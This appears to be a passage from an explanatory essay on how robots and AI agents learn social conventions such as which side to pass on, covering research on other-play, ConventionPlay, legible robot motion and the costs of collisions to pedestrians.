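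Lerer and Peysakhovich had to raise the collision penalty gradually over the first half of training, because otherwise the drivers could get stuck never moving. The groups of people described earlier also coordinated better when the stake rose gradually. A learner that faces a high penalty for failure from the start may learn to avoid failure by doing nothing, and never develop a convention. However, the final collision penalty was the same for every group of drivers, so the experiment does not show whether a higher one would have made the conventions stronger.

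A robot on a pavement might need to watch only a couple of people to learn which side to keep to. Suppose it starts with no idea whether the custom is left or right, and that 81% of people follow whichever it is. Each person it sees passing on the right multiplies the odds in favour of "keep right" by 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3. After one person the robot should be 81% sure of the custom, and after a second who passes on the same side it should be 95% sure. If the second person passes on the other side, it should be back to 50%.

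A machine can learn more about a convention by watching two people than by watching one person twice, because one person may have a habit of their own. In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) propose a model of how people tell personal habits from shared ones in language. In their model, people start with expectations about their whole community, adjust them for each partner, and gradually come to expect a habit from strangers once several partners have shared it. In one experiment they discuss, pairs spent six rounds developing short names for abstract figures. When a new listener took over, the speakers went back to longer descriptions. A hospital robot that learned in this way could come to expect one nurse to pass on the left without expecting the same of every visitor.

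Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, separated what a task requires from what a particular partner happens to do. Their program has one module for all partners and another for each partner, and it combines the two to choose an action. With a new partner, it keeps the shared module and starts a new partner module. A driverless car taken from Britain to France could keep its skill at steering and braking and relearn only which side of the road to drive on. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026), a robot's basic reward depends only on reaching its destination without hitting pedestrians, and keeping left or right is a separate rule.

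Shih and colleagues also tested whether people carry habits from one task to another. They had 23 pairs practice choosing the same option without communicating, then gave them a new task. Pairs matched on the first try much more often when the new task had the same two equally good options as before than when the two good options were new. We can therefore expect a habit that a machine has worked out with someone to survive some changes in the task.

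### What if there is nobody to watch?

Sometimes a machine meets a stranger without having seen how anyone around it behaves. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A machine that has practised with a copy of itself will have settled on one of the nine, but a machine from another laboratory will probably have settled on a different one. Strangers who choose among the nine at random score 0.11 on average, but they score 0.9 if both choose the tenth, which each can pick out because it is the only one of its kind. Schelling's crossroads on a map full of houses was a good meeting place for the same reason.

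A method called other-play trains a machine with a partner whose labels for interchangeable things are shuffled at random. In the card game Hanabi, for example, one player's red may be the other's blue. An agreement such as "a hint about red means play your newest card" then stops working, and the machine has to find a strategy that doesn't need it.

Hanabi players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they give hints to score up to 25 points together. Programs trained in the ordinary way scored about 24 with their training partners but only 2.5 with programs from other training runs. Other-play raised the score with programs from other runs to 15.3, or to 22.1 when combined with another improvement. Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play with two programs. The players averaged 15.75 points with an other-play program and 9.15 with a leading program that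 had practised only with itself.

However, other-play is a poor way to teach a machine which side of the road to drive on. Left and right are interchangeable, so a machine trained this way does not learn to favour either, even though the people around it settled on one long ago. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that machines designed to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners who use them.

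Other-play also can't help when the options are all alike and nobody has settled on one. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested this with two programs that had to pick the same one of five cards. With other-play alone, the programs matched no more often than chance (20%). The researchers then let each program see where its partner was attending during seven steps before the final choice, and trained both to focus on the cards rather than the background. With both changes, programs from separate training runs matched 82% of the time.

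These programs learned a way of reaching agreement rather than a particular answer, so they were coordinating spontaneously. But each program received an exact map of its partner's attention. A pedestrian can't supply such a map, so a robot would have to estimate it from the direction of the person's eyes and head. Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners and leave open whether the method would work with people.

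### Testing whether a partner will switch

Lerer and Peysakhovich's drivers adopt whatever convention they find. A machine that always does this would never discover when a partner could just as easily use a better one. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train a program to find out whether its partner could.

One training method starts with a set of partners that each stick to one convention. It then trains a second set to adapt to some of the conventions but never all of them. The final program practises with both sets. It cannot tell at first whether a partner will adapt, so it learns to try a more valuable convention for a while and to switch to the partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow.

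The researchers used three games. In one, partners had 20 rounds to match each other's actions. In another, they had to meet at one of six landmarks, and in the last they had to divide up the work of manufacturing an object. Each game had three sets of payoffs. The conventions were all equally valuable in one set, only some differed in value in another, and all differed in the third. The table shows normalised scores for the third set, with the best result from any competing method for comparison. (The figures for ConventionPlay come from the version that groups conventions by a method called spectral clustering.)

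| Game | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best other method | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Manufacturing | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The advantage with adaptable partners was largest in the manufacturing game, where programs trained by other methods often got stuck, each waiting for its partner to commit.

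Sriraman and colleagues summarise the results for ConventionPlay as a gain of 10–50% with adaptable partners and a loss of 0–5% with fixed ones when conventions differ in value. But their tables include a loss of about 9% with fixed partners, in the manufacturing game where only some conventions differed in value. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 there, and the best other method scored 81.3. It also scored about 7 points lower with fixed partners when all the conventions were equally valuable, even though there was no better convention to look for.

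These payoffs changed how much better one convention was than another, but they did not increase the loss from failing to coordinate. A larger loss would matter a great deal here, because the program learns about its partner by failing to coordinate. In the matching game, when a partner stuck to the worst convention, the program took 3 to 6 rounds to switch to it, while most other programs switched within 1 to 3.

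Suppose that testing whether a partner will switch to a better convention causes three extra failures, each with a loss of *L*, and that 14 rounds remain afterwards. If half of all partners will switch, and the new convention is worth *G* more per round, the test gains 14 × 0.5 × *G* = 7*G* on average. This exceeds the 3*L* lost only if *G* is more than about 0.43 × *L*. A greater loss from failure is therefore a good reason to accept an existing convention instead of trying to change it. For example, a kitchen robot might reasonably test whether the cook would prefer a different division of labour, but a driverless car should not test whether oncoming traffic would keep left.

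### Showing which side the robot will take

A robot can also make itself easier to adjust to. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, distinguish legible from predictable motion. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently work out the robot's intention from it. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the intention would expect. A robot that drives straight down the middle of a hallway is predictable, and its destination is obvious, but someone walking towards it can't tell from its path which side it will pass on.

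Their model of the walker's belief compares how well the robot's movement so far fits each possible intention. With two sides to choose from, the probability that the walker gives to the right-hand side is

*e*^(−*C*(right)/λ) / (*e*^(−*C*(right)/λ) + *e*^(−*C*(left)/λ))

Here *C* measures how wasteful the robot's movement would be if it intended to pass on that side, and λ measures how inattentive the walker is. Suppose the robot has drifted to the right, so that *C* is 1 for the right and 3 for the left. An attentive walker (λ = 1) would be 88% sure that the robot would pass on the right, but a distracted one (λ = 4) would be only 62% sure. To make the distracted walker 88% sure, the robot would need a difference in *C* of 8 instead of 2, so it would have to exaggerate its movement or start earlier.

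Goyal and colleagues tested several versions with people who walked back and forth along a hallway, placing stickers at each end, while a robot travelled the other way. In the first study, of 45 people, walkers moved more smoothly when the robot signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination. They also rated it as more competent and less demanding. This was especially true when the robot updated its choice of side as they approached. In a second study of 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

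The version that updated its choice combines the two ways of coordinating. A robot could begin by leaning towards the customary side, then switch sides if the walker clearly heads there too. Timing also matters. The system in *Look Further* begins to make room from 8 metres away, which leaves four seconds before they meet if the walker approaches at 1.3 metres per second and the robot moves at 0.7. A signal must also be large enough to notice, which is why ships' officers have to avoid a series of small turns.

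*Walking with Robots* (2026) reports that most research on robots moving among people takes place in simulations and laboratories. A laboratory hallway with one robot and one volunteer is much simpler than a station at rush hour.

### What if only the person gets hurt?

Two exes who meet both lose their coffee. If a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, however, the pedestrian may need a hip replacement, while the robot may need a new wheel but loses nothing it cares about. The stakes of failure therefore depend on whose losses the robot's designers include.

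Suppose that slowing down costs the robot's owner 50 cents in lost time per encounter and prevents one collision in every 1,000 encounters. A collision costs the owner $100 in repairs and does the pedestrian $20,000 worth of harm. If the designers count only the repairs, slowing down saves an average of 10 cents per encounter, which is less than it costs. If they also count the pedestrian's injury, it saves $20.10. Making the owner pay for injuries would bring the two calculations closer together, but only as far as courts and insurers can identify the harm and put a price on it.

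Unequal stakes also affect who gives way. A person has good reason to step aside for a heavy robot, and a robot that learns from such encounters may learn that people move if it keeps going. It could then have an excellent collision record because pedestrians do all the avoiding. Goyal and colleagues guard against this by measuring the robot's share of the avoidance. They also describe a method by Geldenbott and Leung that combines legible motion with a fair division of this effort. An equal division may still leave too much to the person, who gets hurt if either party misjudges the other.

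Current training methods mostly leave this problem out. ConventionPlay gives both partners the same reward, so neither can lose more than the other. Lerer and Peysakhovich likewise left conflicts of interest to later research.

The robot could stop whenever it meets someone. In a study that *Look Further* describes, people rated stopping as the most polite and trustworthy behaviour, and passing at speed as the worst. But a robot that stops for everyone may never get across a busy lobby. Marpally and colleagues warn that training robots to keep a fixed distance from all pedestrians can leave them frozen in a crowd. Stopping can also cause harm, as it did when robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut.

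### Exceptions, and a reflex that stays on

A machine sometimes has to break its usual rule, as a driver does when a fallen tree blocks the lane. But it can misjudge when to make an exception, as Waymo's cars did at school buses. Before making an exception, a machine should therefore consider how often it misreads such situations and whether the other party can see the reason for the exception.

Where slowing down is safe, it gives the machine time to check both, as resource-rational contractualism would recommend, and gives other people time to react. On a motorway, though, stopping to think can be the most dangerous choice, so designers need to decide in advance what a self-driving car should do there.

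A machine can also follow a rule and adjust when it sees trouble, a combination the earlier calculations left out. Suppose adjusting prevents four out of five of the failures that a wrong convention would cause, reducing that failure rate from 50% to 10%. The machine then needs to be only about 51% sure of the convention, instead of 90%. The robot that always kept right on the pavement would fail in 2% of encounters instead of 9.6%, compared with 5% if it followed no rule.

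Even a machine that is almost certain should leave avoidance on. At 99.9% confidence, with the same invented numbers, avoidance prevents about 4 failures in every 10,000 encounters. That hardly matters if a failure is a bumped elbow, but it matters a great deal for a car that meets thousands of others every week. More harmful failures are therefore a reason to keep adjusting as well as to have a reliable rule. Freire and colleagues likewise kept avoidance on in their real-time robots, whichever destination the robots chose.

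The convention and the reflex still have to work together. If a robot dodges left where people keep right, it may move into someone's path, so the convention should determine which way it dodges unless that side is blocked. Designers must decide in advance which takes priority when the rule and the reflex disagree. The pilots over Überlingen needed someone to have made that decision for them. False alarms also count as failures, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind.

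Avoiding collisions is different from keeping away from people. Freire and colleagues suggest that in games where both players need to reach the same place, the reflex should draw them together. A robot that hands someone a cup of tea has to come close and let their fingers touch the cup, but be ready to pull back if the tea is about to spill.
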